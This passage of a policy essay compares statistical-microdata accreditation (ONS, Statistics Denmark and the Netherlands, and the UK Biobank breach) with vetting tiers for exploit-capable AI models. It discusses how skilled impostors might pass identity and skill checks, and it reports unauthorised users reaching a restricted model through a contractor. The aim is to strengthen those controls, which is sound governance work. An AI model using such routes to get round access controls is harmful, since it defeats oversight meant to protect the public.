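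The evidence that this training works is thin. Green and Ritchie call the approach highly successful, but they are assessing their own course. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Singer and Diab, in which people who had learned about ethics passively were more likely than active learners to judge an unethical situation acceptable. That favours discussion and exercises over lectures, though the experiment measured judgement in a classroom. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) found that over 80% of the users surveyed considered the training valuable. Researchers also believed it helped them prepare results for release. Their opinion matters because people are more likely to follow rules they understand, but it doesn't establish that trained researchers cause fewer breaches.

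Better evidence would require records that link each incident to the researcher's training. In September 2025, the panel that oversees accreditation approved a formal procedure for organisations that host data to report incidents. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025) record that the panel suggested extending the procedure to accredited researchers and that officials agreed to consider this.

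Green and Ritchie describe the risk of malicious misuse by "genuine researchers" as vanishingly small. That claim depends heavily on the word "genuine", which excludes anyone who became a researcher to get at the data. Hafner and colleagues argue that if malicious intruders are a real danger in licensed or secure files, accreditation is at fault, and agencies should fix it instead of degrading the data for everyone. One manageable check they suggest is whether someone really has a social science degree and works for a university. This would expose a false CV, but it would not detect bad intentions in someone whose degree and job are real.

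### What AI companies ask of individuals

Anthropic collects stronger evidence of identity than the UK scheme does, but weaker evidence of competence. It requires Defense Access applicants to present a physical, original identity document, and it may request a live selfie, which makes it harder to apply with somebody else's passport. Applicants also describe their security work and how they will use the model, and they accept the programme's terms.

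The requirements do not include a course or test. Individuals also do not have to prove any skill to get Defense Access, though links to evidence that the company can verify independently will speed up the review. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

The next level, which only organisations can join, makes proof of skill compulsory. A company's own testing team can show that its members hold certifications such as OSCP, whose exam requires candidates to break into practice machines. It can also point to published research or conference talks, or submit a test report with the confidential parts removed. A specialist testing firm can cite a recent entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, that credits the firm with reporting the flaw.

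These are sensible tests of whether someone can do security work, but competence affects risk differently in the two fields. A well-trained economist is less likely to publish a table that identifies a firm, which is the harm the ONS worries about most. A skilled penetration tester is also less likely to crash a client's server by accident, but skill makes a malicious tester more dangerous. The same certificate is therefore equally good evidence of a lower risk of accidents and a greater ability to do deliberate harm.

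Training may therefore be the part of the UK scheme most worth copying. Honest security workers can mistakenly run a tool against the wrong company's servers, leave a working exploit in a shared folder, or publish details of a flaw before its maker has fixed it. A short course with a test could cover all three mistakes with little burden on applicants. It would not stop a criminal, who could pass the test and ignore the training.

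### The skilled, patient impostor

A check makes a group of users safer only if malicious applicants fail it more often than honest ones do. The relationship can be written in terms of odds:

odds of malice after passing = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are malicious. An identity check puts off 7 of the 10, who don't want to give their real names, and loses 10% of the honest applicants. That leaves 3 malicious users and 891 honest ones, so the malicious share falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300.

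Now the company adds a skills test. The 3 remaining impostors are experts and all pass, but a third of the honest applicants, 297 people, are beginners and fail. The programme now has 3 malicious users and 594 honest ones, so the malicious share rises to about 1 in 200.

The numbers are invented, and a skill test would work better if many of the malicious applicants were beginners. Many may well be, and that could matter a lot, because a beginner gains more than an expert from a model that writes exploits. The test is weakest against skilled, patient impostors, who already have the certificates or can take a year to earn them.

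Identity checks are more useful against such a person, mainly because they create accountability. Someone who has handed over a passport and a selfie knows that the police could find them. This deters people who have something to lose and live where the police would act, but not someone whose government protects them or who pays a stranger to apply with genuine documents and pass on the access.

Neither scheme has a good test of intention. The UK declaration and the description of work that Anthropic requests both rely on the applicant's honesty, and an impostor can copy an honest tester's description. A long public record is a better test. Someone who has spent five years reporting serious flaws to software makers has repeatedly had the chance to sell those flaws to criminals, and has apparently chosen not to. An impostor can build the same record only by giving up the same opportunities,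 although a patient one might report minor flaws and keep the most valuable ones for private use.

Exploits also offer a stronger financial motive for deception than microdata does. Stealing microdata through accreditation would take a degree or years of research, an employer, a course, an approved project and a way to get the data out, and would usually yield records that are hard to turn into cash. An exploit for a popular program can be worth a great deal, and an individual can apply for Defense Access with little more than a document and a description of the work. Defense Access still restricts exploit development, which limits what an impostor gains by lying. The low rate of malice at the facility Hafner and colleagues describe is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies should expect, and the companies' own programmes have no comparable ten-year record.

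### A bug hunter with a pseudonym

Bug hunters look for flaws in other people's software and report them, often for a reward. A self-taught bug hunter might have worked alone for six years, with no degree or employer, and be known only by a pseudonym. If software makers have credited that pseudonym with dozens of serious findings, the bug hunter has about as good a record of skill and intention as anyone in the field could offer.

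The hunter has no reason to apply for wage records, but a hypothetical application tests the UK criteria. It would almost certainly fail under the existing rules. Without a degree, the hunter needs three years of quantitative research experience, and the ONS's examples of suitable experience include statistical testing and work with census or survey data. The proposed wording, two years of "applied research experience", is looser, and an assessor might accept vulnerability research. The hunter would still lack the organisational email address needed to open an account, and would have to appear on a public register unless the authority accepted exceptional reasons not to.

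A security version of the scheme could require experience in security research instead of quantitative research, and the bug hunter would then meet the competence requirement. The problems with the employer and the register would remain. Publishing names makes sense for economists, who publish under their own names anyway, but a bug hunter may have good reasons to use a pseudonym. For instance, criminals whose methods they have exposed might try to find them.

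Anthropic would probably grant Defense Access to an independent bug bounty hunter. It lists bug bounty hunters as eligible applicants, doesn't require a degree, and permits independent bug hunting if they follow the rules of each reward scheme. They would have to give Anthropic their legal name but wouldn't have to make it public, which is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI also accepts individuals for its lower tier, Daybreak Blue.

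But the six years of work might not count, because the credits are under a pseudonym that doesn't match the name on the hunter's passport. Anthropic could then know only that the hunter is a real person who describes some plausible work. It would know as much about a beginner, and would give both the same access. Neither could get Red Team Access for exploit development, however good their record.

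A company could fix the mismatch without making the pseudonym public. It could ask the hunter to prove control of the account that holds the credits by posting an agreed code from it. A reward platform that has paid the hunter for years could also confirm privately that the account belongs to the person named on the passport. The platform's confirmation would be better evidence, since an account can pass from one person to another.

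The UK's provisional status would not help the hunter, because it requires a supervisor from the same organisation and the hunter doesn't belong to one. It is also meant for people who still lack qualifications or experience. The hunter has plenty of relevant experience but no one to answer for them.

A modified version without the shared employer could be useful. An established researcher who already has higher-tier access could agree to supervise the hunter for a fixed period, see which targets the hunter is working on, and review each exploit before the hunter sends it to anyone. A careless supervisor would risk losing their own access. Someone who works in the same field can also notice things a form doesn't reveal, such as a flaw the hunter found in March and still hasn't reported in June.

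Supervision would work best against carelessness. A supervisor who works for a different organisation, or for none, can't inspect the hunter's computer and will see only what the hunter chooses to share. A patient impostor could behave well until the supervision ended. Even so, supervised access to some exploit development seems better than the present rule, which excludes the hunter because of employment status, regardless of six years of good conduct.

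## Institutions as sponsors: who answers for the researcher

An economist who wants wage records usually has a university that answers for their conduct. The AI companies' stricter access tiers also depend on a sponsor, but an independent bug hunter has no one to answer for them, even if they can prove their skill and identity.

A full sponsor vouches for its people, supervises their work, pays for the access and the security around it, and shares the punishment if something goes wrong. The prospect of punishment makes the vouching more believable, because a university that could lose access for all its economists has a stronger reason to check a new applicant than one that only signs a form.

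### How statistical agencies approve institutions

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, approves the institution before it considers any individual. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 557/2013*, only a recognised research entity may ask for confidential data. A university or institute must show that research is one of its purposes, that it has a record of good published work, that it reaches its conclusions independently, and that it can keep the data secure. Its representative then signs a confidentiality undertaking that covers every researcher who will have access. According to Eurostat, this commits the institution to preventing violations and acting on any that occur. The researchers also sign their own declarations.

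Statistics Denmark vets the group that will do the work more closely. Its *Authorisation of institutions* requires a permanent research environment with a manager and at least three people who have experience of handling large datasets. A private group must be at least a year old. The manager accepts responsibility for the authorisation and for making sure everyone follows the rules. Aarhus University's *Guidelines and Criteria for use of Microdata from Statistics Denmark* (2024) explains that when several institutions collaborate, only one of them is responsible for the project.

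In the Netherlands, the head of the institution applies for an authorisation, and each project then needs its own agreement. Statistics Netherlands' *Beleidskader Maatregelenbeleid* (2025), a policy on breaches, acknowledges that the office doesn't check between renewals whether an institution still meets the conditions. Renewal comes after one or three years, and until then the office relies on the institution to report changes. It focuses its monitoring on researchers because it considers human behaviour the main risk. For example, it checks that they still have the right employment relationship and that they log in from within the European Economic Area.

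The ONS accredits researchers individually and gives the institution a smaller role. Under an Assured Organisational Connectivity agreement, accredited researchers can connect to the Secure Research Service from their organisation's offices, or from home if the ONS has also approved that. The organisation must first meet physical, technical and governance standards. The University of York's *ONS research data access* describes how the university approves its researchers' registration forms and registers secure rooms. St George's, University of London's *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) makes the deputy principal for research responsible for the contract.

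The United States puts more of the responsibility on the individual researcher. Universities and other partners host the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms where researchers use confidential records from the Census Bureau and other agencies. Each outside researcher must obtain Special Sworn Status, which includes a background check and an oath of confidentiality, and can go to prison for breaking that oath.

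The European systems differ most in what they offer when an institution has no approval of its own.

| Agency | What an approved institution does | Options without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | Signs an undertaking for all its researchers | None for confidential files |
| Statistics Denmark | Appoints a manager who answers for the group | Pay the agency to do the analysis, or, for public bodies, an authorised consultancy |
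| Statistics Netherlands | Answers for compliance on every project | Pay the agency to do the study |
| ONS | Provides secure offices and connections | Accredited researchers book a secure room |

The ONS arrangement is the most generous to researchers at small institutions. They may have to travel to a secure room, but they can do the same research as those whose university has an agreement. ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* reports that the number of agreements grew by 20 in a year, so fewer researchers should need to travel.

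### When a whole institution loses access

Statistics Denmark's *Sanction rules* distinguishes thoughtless or accidental breaches from deliberate ones, such as trying to identify someone in the data. After a single minor breach, the agency closes access for the user and everyone else on the project. If breaches continue, it can close access for all users and projects at the institution. The length of the suspension depends on how many breaches the institution has had in two years.

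| Breach in two years | Less severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Until the agency can approve the institution's report | Three months |
| Second | One month | Three months, with possible loss of authorisation |
| Third | Three months | Six months |
| Fourth | Case by case, with possible loss of authorisation | Case by case, with possible loss of authorisation |

The institution must explain what happened and how it will prevent a repeat. Statistics Denmark asks who met, when, and what they decided, and does not accept statements of intent. It doesn't start processing the case until the report is adequate, so an institution that responds slowly prolongs its own researcher's suspension.

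The Dutch policy can punish an institution sooner. Serious breaches include working in a public place and letting an unauthorised person use the system. The listed measures are a suspension of three to six months for the researcher, closure of the project for up to six months, and suspension of the institution's authorisation. These apply together, so under the policy as written, a whole university could lose its access because one researcher worked in a café. But Statistics Netherlands may send warnings first, depending on how serious the breach is. It describes suspension as a way to restore compliance and says it should end once the institution has fixed the problem.

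Collective punishment gives colleagues a reason to watch each other, but also to keep quiet about breaches. Suppose a Danish institution discovers its second minor breach in two years. Reporting it would bring a one-month suspension. Suppose also that if the institution hid the breach and the agency found out, the agency would treat the case as severe and impose three months. Hiding the breach would then lead to less lost access on average if the chance of discovery were below one in three.

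Statistics Denmark reduces this temptation by treating prompt notification as a mitigating circumstance. It also ignores earlier breaches more than two years old. The risk of losing its authorisation altogether should further discourage an institution from concealing a breach.

### The UK Biobank breach

In April 2026, data from UK Biobank, a charity that holds health information on about 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale on a Chinese e-commerce platform. Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026) reported that the charity, the platform's owner Alibaba, and the UK and Chinese governments had the listings removed before anyone bought the data. UK Biobank had released the data, without names, to approved institutions for approved research.

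UK Biobank (2026) traced one listing to Xiangya Hospital in China. The researcher in charge confirmed that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale. UK Biobank linked a second listing to a project at two other Chinese hospitals, and a third to an approved application at Tongji Hospital. It banned the individuals and academic institutions it held responsible.

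Xiangya had an approved project and at least one registered user, but neither protected the data from somebody else in the same building. Better vetting of the registered colleague might not have helped, unless it had shown that they were willing to share a password or careless about protecting it. The Dutch policy classes lending a password as a minor breach, which seems too lenient given what the borrower can do with it.

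The breach also affected researchers who had nothing to do with it, because UK Biobank paused access for everyone while it investigated, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). In *A message to our participants*, the charity promised daily monitoring of exported files and an automated system to stop anyone taking participants' data off the platform, measures that rely less on the institutions. *Nature* and the charity both describe bans as well, but a ban can't retrieve data that someone has already copied off the platform.

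*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough. The evidence supports that, but it doesn't show that vetting is useless, because nobody knows how many bad applicants it kept out. Three of the inquiry's six members were UK Biobank trustees, and *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, from the campaign group medConfidential, calls the inquiry neither comprehensive nor forensic. Xiangya's explanation came from the researcher in charge, who had an obvious interest in blaming someone outside the registered team.

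### Organisation-only access to AI models

Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25, so a large company has to choose the people who need the model most. It also lets an organisation add only people on the team named in its application, so a bank approved for its penetration testers can't give spare places to its web developers.

In the company's developer console, every administrator counts towards the organisation's user cap. If the organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The penalty is harsh for what may be a clerical mistake, but it gives administrators a good reason to keep the list of users short.

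To get Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must prove it has a real security programme. It can use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an auditor's SOC 2 Type II report on how its controls worked over time, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A specialist testing firm can instead show full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or an accreditation from a body such as CREST.

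Smaller firms without those credentials have a separate route. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, client reference or statement of work. This is close to Denmark's requirement of one year and three experienced people. Both rules exclude a company set up last month to get access, but neither would stop a criminal group willing to wait a year.

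The proofs are good evidence that an organisation exists and does security work, but weaker evidence that it supervises its testers well. A company could earn an ISO certificate for how it protects its own information and still fail to notice a tester attacking a system outside the agreed list.

A testing firm uses its access on its clients' systems, and Anthropic requires separate approval for that work. The standard approval covers only an organisation's own security work and independent bug hunting. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. A company that relies on outside testers can't lend them its account, because the testing firm must apply for its own access.

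OpenAI's terms for organisations joining Trusted Access for Cyber make the sponsor responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys. The sponsor may give access only to its own personnel who need it, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can end the access without a refund.

The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a successful claim over use that broke the terms. The usual contractual limits on the customer's liability do not apply, but government bodies that cannot legally accept the duty to cover costs are exempt from it. Statistical agencies mostly threaten to withdraw access, whereas OpenAI can also demand money. The clause mainly protects OpenAI, and it would not give a hospital whose systems failed after an attack any new right to compensation.

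Unlimited liability is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. If a tester at a firm worth £1 million causes £5 million of damage, the firm may go bankrupt with most of the bill unpaid. Insurance could cover more of it, but OpenAI's terms don't require any.

A company that chooses its customers carefully can still lose control of access to its model through a contractor. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a group of unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party contractor's access. It happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its restricted release of the same model. The contractor was not one of the defenders Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing, so the incident isn't evidence that those organisations were poor sponsors. But as in the Xiangya case, unapproved people ended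 up with an approved party's access.

### Three tests of a sponsor

A sponsor is useful if it can do things that a distant agency or AI company can't. The argument depends on three premises:

1. The sponsor knows its people well enough to vouch for them.
2. It can supervise what they do with their access.
3. It would lose enough from misuse to take both jobs seriously.

A university, a ten-person testing firm and a large security vendor satisfy these premises to different degrees.

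A university knows its permanent staff well, but its students and visitors may stay for only a few months, and the person who signs the agreement rarely knows them. A deputy principal can confirm that a doctoral student is enrolled, but the student's supervisor may be the only one who knows that the student has money problems or shares passwords. The signatory at a large vendor rarely knows the users either, but the vendor usually has background checks and personnel files to compensate.

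A ten-person firm is in the best position to vouch for its researchers because everyone there knows everyone else. But if the untrustworthy person is the owner, the sponsor and the user are effectively the same, and the firm's promise adds little to the owner's own. For a small firm, an AI company should therefore give more weight to outside evidence, such as a client reference it can check by telephone.

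Supervision is hardest at a university, because academics choose their own problems, often work on their own laptops and expect not to be monitored. A university can control a secure room for official statistics, but monitoring a security lab's daily use of a model would be much more intrusive. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but Red Team Access is for testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive security. A research group that studies new kinds of exploit is neither, so it may struggle to qualify even if its university would make a good sponsor.

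The vendor is probably the strongest supervisor, because it can issue the computers, record their use and pay someone to read the records. The small firm can supervise informally, since its director may review every report before a client sees it. But a director who is also a busy tester may have little time to look at how colleagues got their results.

The third premise depends on how much each sponsor has at stake. Suppose extra supervision would cut the yearly chance of serious misuse from 3% to 1%. The saving is that difference multiplied by the loss:

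value of supervision = reduction in probability × loss from misuse

A vendor that would lose £10 million in damages and cancelled contracts should be willing to spend up to £200,000 a year. The small firm can't lose more than the £1 million it is worth, so the same reduction in risk is worth only £20,000 to it. That may still be enough, because supervising ten people in one office costs little. Losing access to the model could also put the firm out of business, which its owners would presumably try hard to avoid.

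At a university, the loss of access often falls on people who had no chance to prevent the mistake. If Statistics Denmark suspends the whole institution, economists in one department lose access because of a mistake in another. The threat of suspension works better if the university responds by making each group leader answer for their own staff. For an exploit-capable model, a university might lose only one lab's access, which may be too little to get senior managers' attention.

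A large vendor creates a different problem, because an AI company that cuts it off also loses its payments and may hesitate to do so over an incident that has not become public. A statistical agency has less reason to be lenient. Statistics Netherlands' *CBS Microdata Services Catalogue 2026* (2026) states that the office bases its charges on cost, so it earns no profit from keeping a careless institution. Anthropic and OpenAI currently keep broad discretion over when to withdraw access, which lets them act quickly but also go easy on a valuable customer. They could make the threat of withdrawal more credible by publishing fixed penalties like Denmark's.

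Sponsorship works best for a vendor with a small named team or a small firm with a long outside record. A university is a reasonable sponsor for access to microdata, where the agency controls the computer system, but a weaker sponsor for access to exploit-capable models unless it supervises the lab much more closely than academics are used to.

### Researchers without a sponsor

The people left out include independent bug hunters, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and testers who have just started a business. A volunteer may maintain a small program that thousands of companies depend on, without belonging to any of them. Anthropic limits such people to Defense Access, and they have no equivalent of the ONS's bookable room.

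A pooled sponsor, an organisation that vouches for many researchers it doesn't employ, could fill part of the gap. This could perhaps be an open-source foundation or a bug bounty platform. Danish research already has something similar on a small scale. According to the Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus's *Onboarding to Statistics Denmark*, a person can use the centre's authorisation by signing an affiliation agreement and receiving a short introduction to data security.

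A bounty platform would be well placed to vouch for researchers because it has years of records on who reported which flaws, and has usually paid the same people. It could also train its members, buy insurance for the group and provide the computers that Anthropic's security conditions require. But it could not easily match an employer's supervision, because a member working alone at home could use the model on an approved target and then use the results for something else. Expulsion from the pool would also be a lighter penalty than losing a salary.

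Existing terms would also need to change. OpenAI restricts access to the customer's own personnel, and Anthropic expects a named team. A cap of 75 would cover few of the thousands of bug hunters.

Collective punishment is especially harsh for a pool. If a pool has 75 members, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious misuse in a given year, the chance that at least one of them causes a suspension that year is 1 − 0.999^75, or about 7%. Over five years it rises to about 31%. Members would lose access because of people they had never met, and a cautious pool might respond by rejecting anyone unusual, including the self-taught hunter it was meant to help. Statistics Denmark responds to a single minor breach by closing access for the user and the project but not for the rest of the institution. This would suit a pool better, provided the sponsor reported the problem promptly.

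A more modest version might work under the current rules. In Denmark, a public body whose research group doesn't qualify can obtain a "client authorisation" and have an authorised consultancy do the analysis. Statistics Denmark makes the consultancy responsible for supervision, while the client remains responsible for the task. Anthropic's managed service has a similar structure. A foundation with Red Team Access and approval for outside work could receive a suspected flaw from an independent researcher, have its staff build the exploit, and return a reviewed report.

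The researcher would get proof that the flaw is real without using the model. This would be slower than direct access, and it would prevent the trial and error that often leads experts to the next flaw. The researcher would also have to trust the foundation's staff with an unpublished discovery that might be worth a large reward. A written agreement on credit and payment would help, as would a rule against staff claiming bounties on flaws that others bring to them.

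## Safe projects: approving a purpose before the work is known

The UK scheme approves each project separately because a university can vouch for an economist without knowing what the economist will study next year. Researchers may use the data only for the approved project. AI companies mostly approve a kind of work, such as penetration testing, and leave the owner of the system being tested to authorize each job.

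### What the panel approves

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) lists five questions for every project. The panel asks whether there is a public benefit, whether the analysis has merit, whether the project is feasible, whether the team has dealt with any risks to privacy, and whether the project has passed a formal ethical review.

The public-interest condition excludes more projects than any other. Under criteria the UK Statistics Authority proposed in 2026, a project's primary purpose must be to serve the public. It can do this, for example, by providing evidence for policy, checking existing research, or significantly extending knowledge of a social or economic trend. The economist who wants to know whether exporting firms pay better could offer the study as evidence for trade policy. A consultancy that wanted the same records to help one client undercut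 its rivals would presumably be rejected, however well trained its staff were.

The proposed text also requires the data to be necessary and proportionate. The economist could ask for each firm's wages and exports, but would have to justify asking for the workers' dates of birth. The application must name everyone who will use the data and explain the expected impact. The team must publish its results openly. In exceptional cases the authority could let a team delay publication or leave out details that would defeat the project's purpose, but the reason would go on a public register. Approval lasts at most five years.

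Staff check applications against a standard tool, and the authority accredits the simpler ones itself, then reports them to the panel for audit. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel five years delivering research*, written by the panel's chair, Paul Boyle, 55% of projects took this route in 2025.

The data owner decides separately whether to supply the data, and may not have decided when the panel considers a project. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) describe a project on business growth that needed tax records, which HM Revenue & Customs had not yet agreed to supply. The panel let the team start exploratory work with ONS data only. Members discussed the risk that applicants would use the panel's approval to pressure a data owner. Under the panel's 2026 terms of reference, the owner should normally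 agree first.

### When the question changes

An ONS project coordinator must get approval before changing a project's purpose or timescale. If the team wants to bring in more data from outside the facility, the ONS reviews the request as it would a new application. The ONS's *The Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service (PASS)* lists scope, data, extensions and team members among the changes that researchers must request.

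UK LLC, a trusted research environment for data from long-running population studies, requires a new application when a change to an approved project would need a new lay summary, the plain-language description of the project. If a team approved to study whether night shifts affect sleep noticed a possible link with diabetes, staff would decide whether the new question needed a new summary, as UK LLC's *Requesting an amendment* explains. A smaller change gets a new letter on the project's reference number, so llc_0006_a becomes llc_0006_b and anyone checking later can see which version the team was working under.

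These rules suit research that starts with a question. The ONS has also offered exploratory projects for researchers who don't yet know whether a study is feasible, but those researchers could not publish anything from the projects. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) record a proposal to withdraw the option. The panel thought low demand suggested the option was unnecessary, and discussed artificial data and simple summary tables as substitutes. It wasn't sure whether some exploratory work would be left with no route.

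The loss would probably be small for economists, but vulnerability research is exploratory almost by definition. A researcher can name the product they will examine and the methods they will try, but can't describe the flaw in advance because the purpose of the project is to find it.

### Why purpose comes first

In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava say they think the purpose of a project should matter more than the other four controls. Participants on their training courses have made good arguments for each of the five as the most important, and Ritchie and Tava usually favoured "safe people". They changed their minds after Australia's long consultation on sharing government data, where most of the concerns were about the project, such as who decides what is in the public interest and how to stop data approved for one purpose from being used for another.

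In their view, the project decision determines whether anyone should use the data. The controls on people, settings and outputs implement that decision, and the level of detail in the data is decided last. If planners can't show at the start that the likely benefits outweigh the costs and reasonable risks, there is no reason to design the other controls.

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared tax and welfare records and demanded repayments from people who often owed nothing. That use of the records would have been unacceptable even with better passwords and better-trained analysts.

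Ritchie and Tava admit that many of the costs and benefits are impossible to measure. They also warn against leaving the judgement to the data holder alone, because an organisation that refuses access to protect its reputation may do society more harm than it spares itself. Both points apply to AI companies, which have a reputation to protect and can't put a figure on the value of a flaw nobody has found yet.

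Their argument about the order of decisions is convincing. But in a statistical facility, approving a purpose also determines which records the staff put in the project's workspace, so an economist approved to study wages never receives the prison records. Approving a security researcher's purpose doesn't restrict the model in this way. If the researcher's tier includes exploit development, the model can write exploits for the approved product and for anything else.

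### Authorisation and scope

Security testing uses authorisation and scope to separate proper work from crime. Authorisation is permission to test a system from someone entitled to give it, usually the owner. Scope is the limit of that permission. A bank might let testers attack its customer website for two weeks, but forbid them to touch the payment system or read real customers' messages. A tester who reaches the payment system through the website is out of scope, even though the bank owns both.

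The authorisation resembles the data owner's consent in UK research, but it involves no judgement of public benefit like the panel's. The bank wants to know whether its own website is secure and doesn't have to consider anyone else's interests.

OpenAI's terms for organisations build on this practice. They allow only "Approved Use Cases", which OpenAI defines as legitimate, defensive and authorised security purposes. The customer describes its intended work when it applies and must report any material change. Failing to report one is a serious breach of contract. Unlike the ONS, however, OpenAI doesn't require the customer to wait for approval of the change before continuing work.

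OpenAI's abuse policy treats a dual-use activity as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. The company limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. It also says that Daybreak is for internal use only and sends organisations with "externally facing workflows" to a separate partner programme. A testing firm whose staff have a client's permission seems to meet the authorisation rule, but may still need the partner programme because the work is for a customer.

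Anthropic distinguishes internal from external use more clearly. It counts independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure as internal use, along with an organisation's work on its own systems. Work for clients is external and needs separate approval, which an organisation can seek only after it has approval for internal use.

Each service or product needs its own external approval. As the rule reads, a firm with 40 clients would apply once for its penetration-testing service, and again if it began selling malware analysis. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but the listed requirements don't include the clients' names. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

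Permission for individual tests comes from elsewhere. When they apply, in-house and government testing teams confirm that each test will be authorised in advance, so they are promising this for tests that nobody has planned yet.

Both companies also have weaker versions of other UK criteria. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, much as the economist must show that the data are necessary. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is the nearest equivalent to a public-interest test, but it doesn't repeat this assessment for each piece of work.

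### What prompts reveal about purpose

A whole series of prompts can be as ambiguous as the request for a Keychain tool. A penetration tester and an intruder might both scan a company's network, find a server with an old flaw, exploit it, collect the passwords stored there and use them to log in to the next machine. The tester has a signed letter from the company, but the model could not verify a letter pasted into the conversation.

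If testers and intruders send the same prompts equally often, reading the prompts doesn't change the odds that a sender is malicious. Anthropic's ban on requests with a stated malicious purpose is sensible, but it catches only people who state one.

Longer records of use may better distinguish testers from thieves, because a tester usually stops after proving that a break-in is possible and writes a report, whereas a thief goes on to copy the customer database. But a thief can split the work between several sessions, or do the incriminating part without the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its questions about identity and professional use won't prevent all misuse, and says they work alongside its other safeguards.

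Stronger evidence would have to come from the owner. An AI company could give the tester a code and ask the owner to publish it in the settings of the domain under test, as website owners already do to prove control to search engines. This would take little effort and would be hard to fake for an intruder who had not yet broken in. But it would only show control of the domain, and another firm may own the servers behind it.

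### A flaw in a shared library

Suppose the maker of a video doorbell hires a testing firm, and a researcher there has approval to examine only that product. The researcher finds a flaw in an open-source video-decoding library that thousands of other products also use. What the researcher may do next would depend on which of three kinds of approval applied.

| Next step | Approval of one project | Approval of a class of work | Owner's authorisation |
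|---|---|---|---|
| Study the library on the researcher's own computer | Allowed only as far as it concerns the doorbell | Allowed | Not needed, because open-source licences permit it |
| Write an exploit that works on other products too | Needs fresh approval | Allowed, if the class includes exploit development | Not needed for copies on the researcher's own computer |
| Try the exploit on another company's live service | Needs fresh approval and that company's permission | Not allowed without that company's permission | Needed from that company |

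A project approval modelled on the UK rules would stop the researcher soonest. A summary that described a security test of one doorbell would no longer fit the work, so by UK LLC's criterion the researcher would have to apply again. Before an exploit for the library existed, somebody would have to consider the risk to everyone who uses it. But the researcher would have to pause the work, while criminals who knew of the flaw could carry on.

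If the approval covered a class of work, the researcher could continue at once. Under Anthropic's rules, though, the work would change category. Testing the doorbell is external use because it is for a client. Investigating the library on the researcher's own initiative, to report the flaw, looks like independent coordinated disclosure, which is internal use. The firm would have both approvals, so the work could continue, but the firm would have to notice the change and record it.

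For live systems, the clearest test is whether the owner has authorised the attack. The doorbell maker can permit attacks on its own product, but not on a rival's. The volunteers who maintain the library can't permit attacks on products that contain it, because they don't own those products.

Authorisation is much less helpful with the exploit itself. The researcher can write and test it on their own computer, without going beyond anyone's permission, and end up with code that could break into thousands of products. The rule protects the systems the researcher touches, but not the people who would suffer if somebody stole the exploit, and those people have no say in whether the researcher should write it.

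### A standing programme with a log of targets

A compromise would be to approve a programme of work in advance, require the team to log every target, and audit the log afterwards. UK statistics is moving partly in this direction. Boyle says the panel already accredits programmes of research and wants to spare researchers a separate application for each hypothesis. In May 2025 the panel accredited a programme on health, work and inequality, and discussed a framework for approving programmes with milestones. It asked for an approval process to run alongside the milestones, so it evidently wanted to keep reviewing programmes after approving them. At the same meeting it warned that broad projects would be difficult to accredit without more detail.

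For security work, the application could name a type of product, such as internet-connected cameras and doorbells, along with the methods, the team, the expected public benefit and an end date. Before each test, the researcher would log the target and either who had authorised the work and within what scope, or why it needed no permission. A software library used in a doorbell would get its own entry as soon as the researcher began to study it separately. The log should leave out technical details of unfixed flaws, since anyone who stole it could use it as a list of easy targets.

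An audit of a small sample would often miss targets that a team had no permission to test. Suppose a team logs 200 targets in a year and has no valid permission for two of them. An auditor who checks 20 entries at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. Checking 60 raises the chance to about 51%. It would be better to check every entry that involves somebody else's live system and sample the rest.

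Even a complete check of the log would not reveal a target the researcher left out, so the auditor would also need the AI company's usage records to look for work that matches no entry. An audit also comes too late to prevent harm. In a trusted research environment, staff can catch a problem when the economist asks to take the results out, but by the time an auditor finds an unauthorised attack, the intruder may have had the stolen files for months.

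The main loss, though, is the public-interest test before each piece of work. A company that sells phone-hacking tools to repressive governments could buy every phone it practises on. As the owner, it would have permission for every target, and its log would be complete and truthful. OpenAI's requirement that work be defensive formally prohibits this, and a careful review of the programme might reject the company. After approval, however, nobody would ask whether a particular exploit was worth creating.

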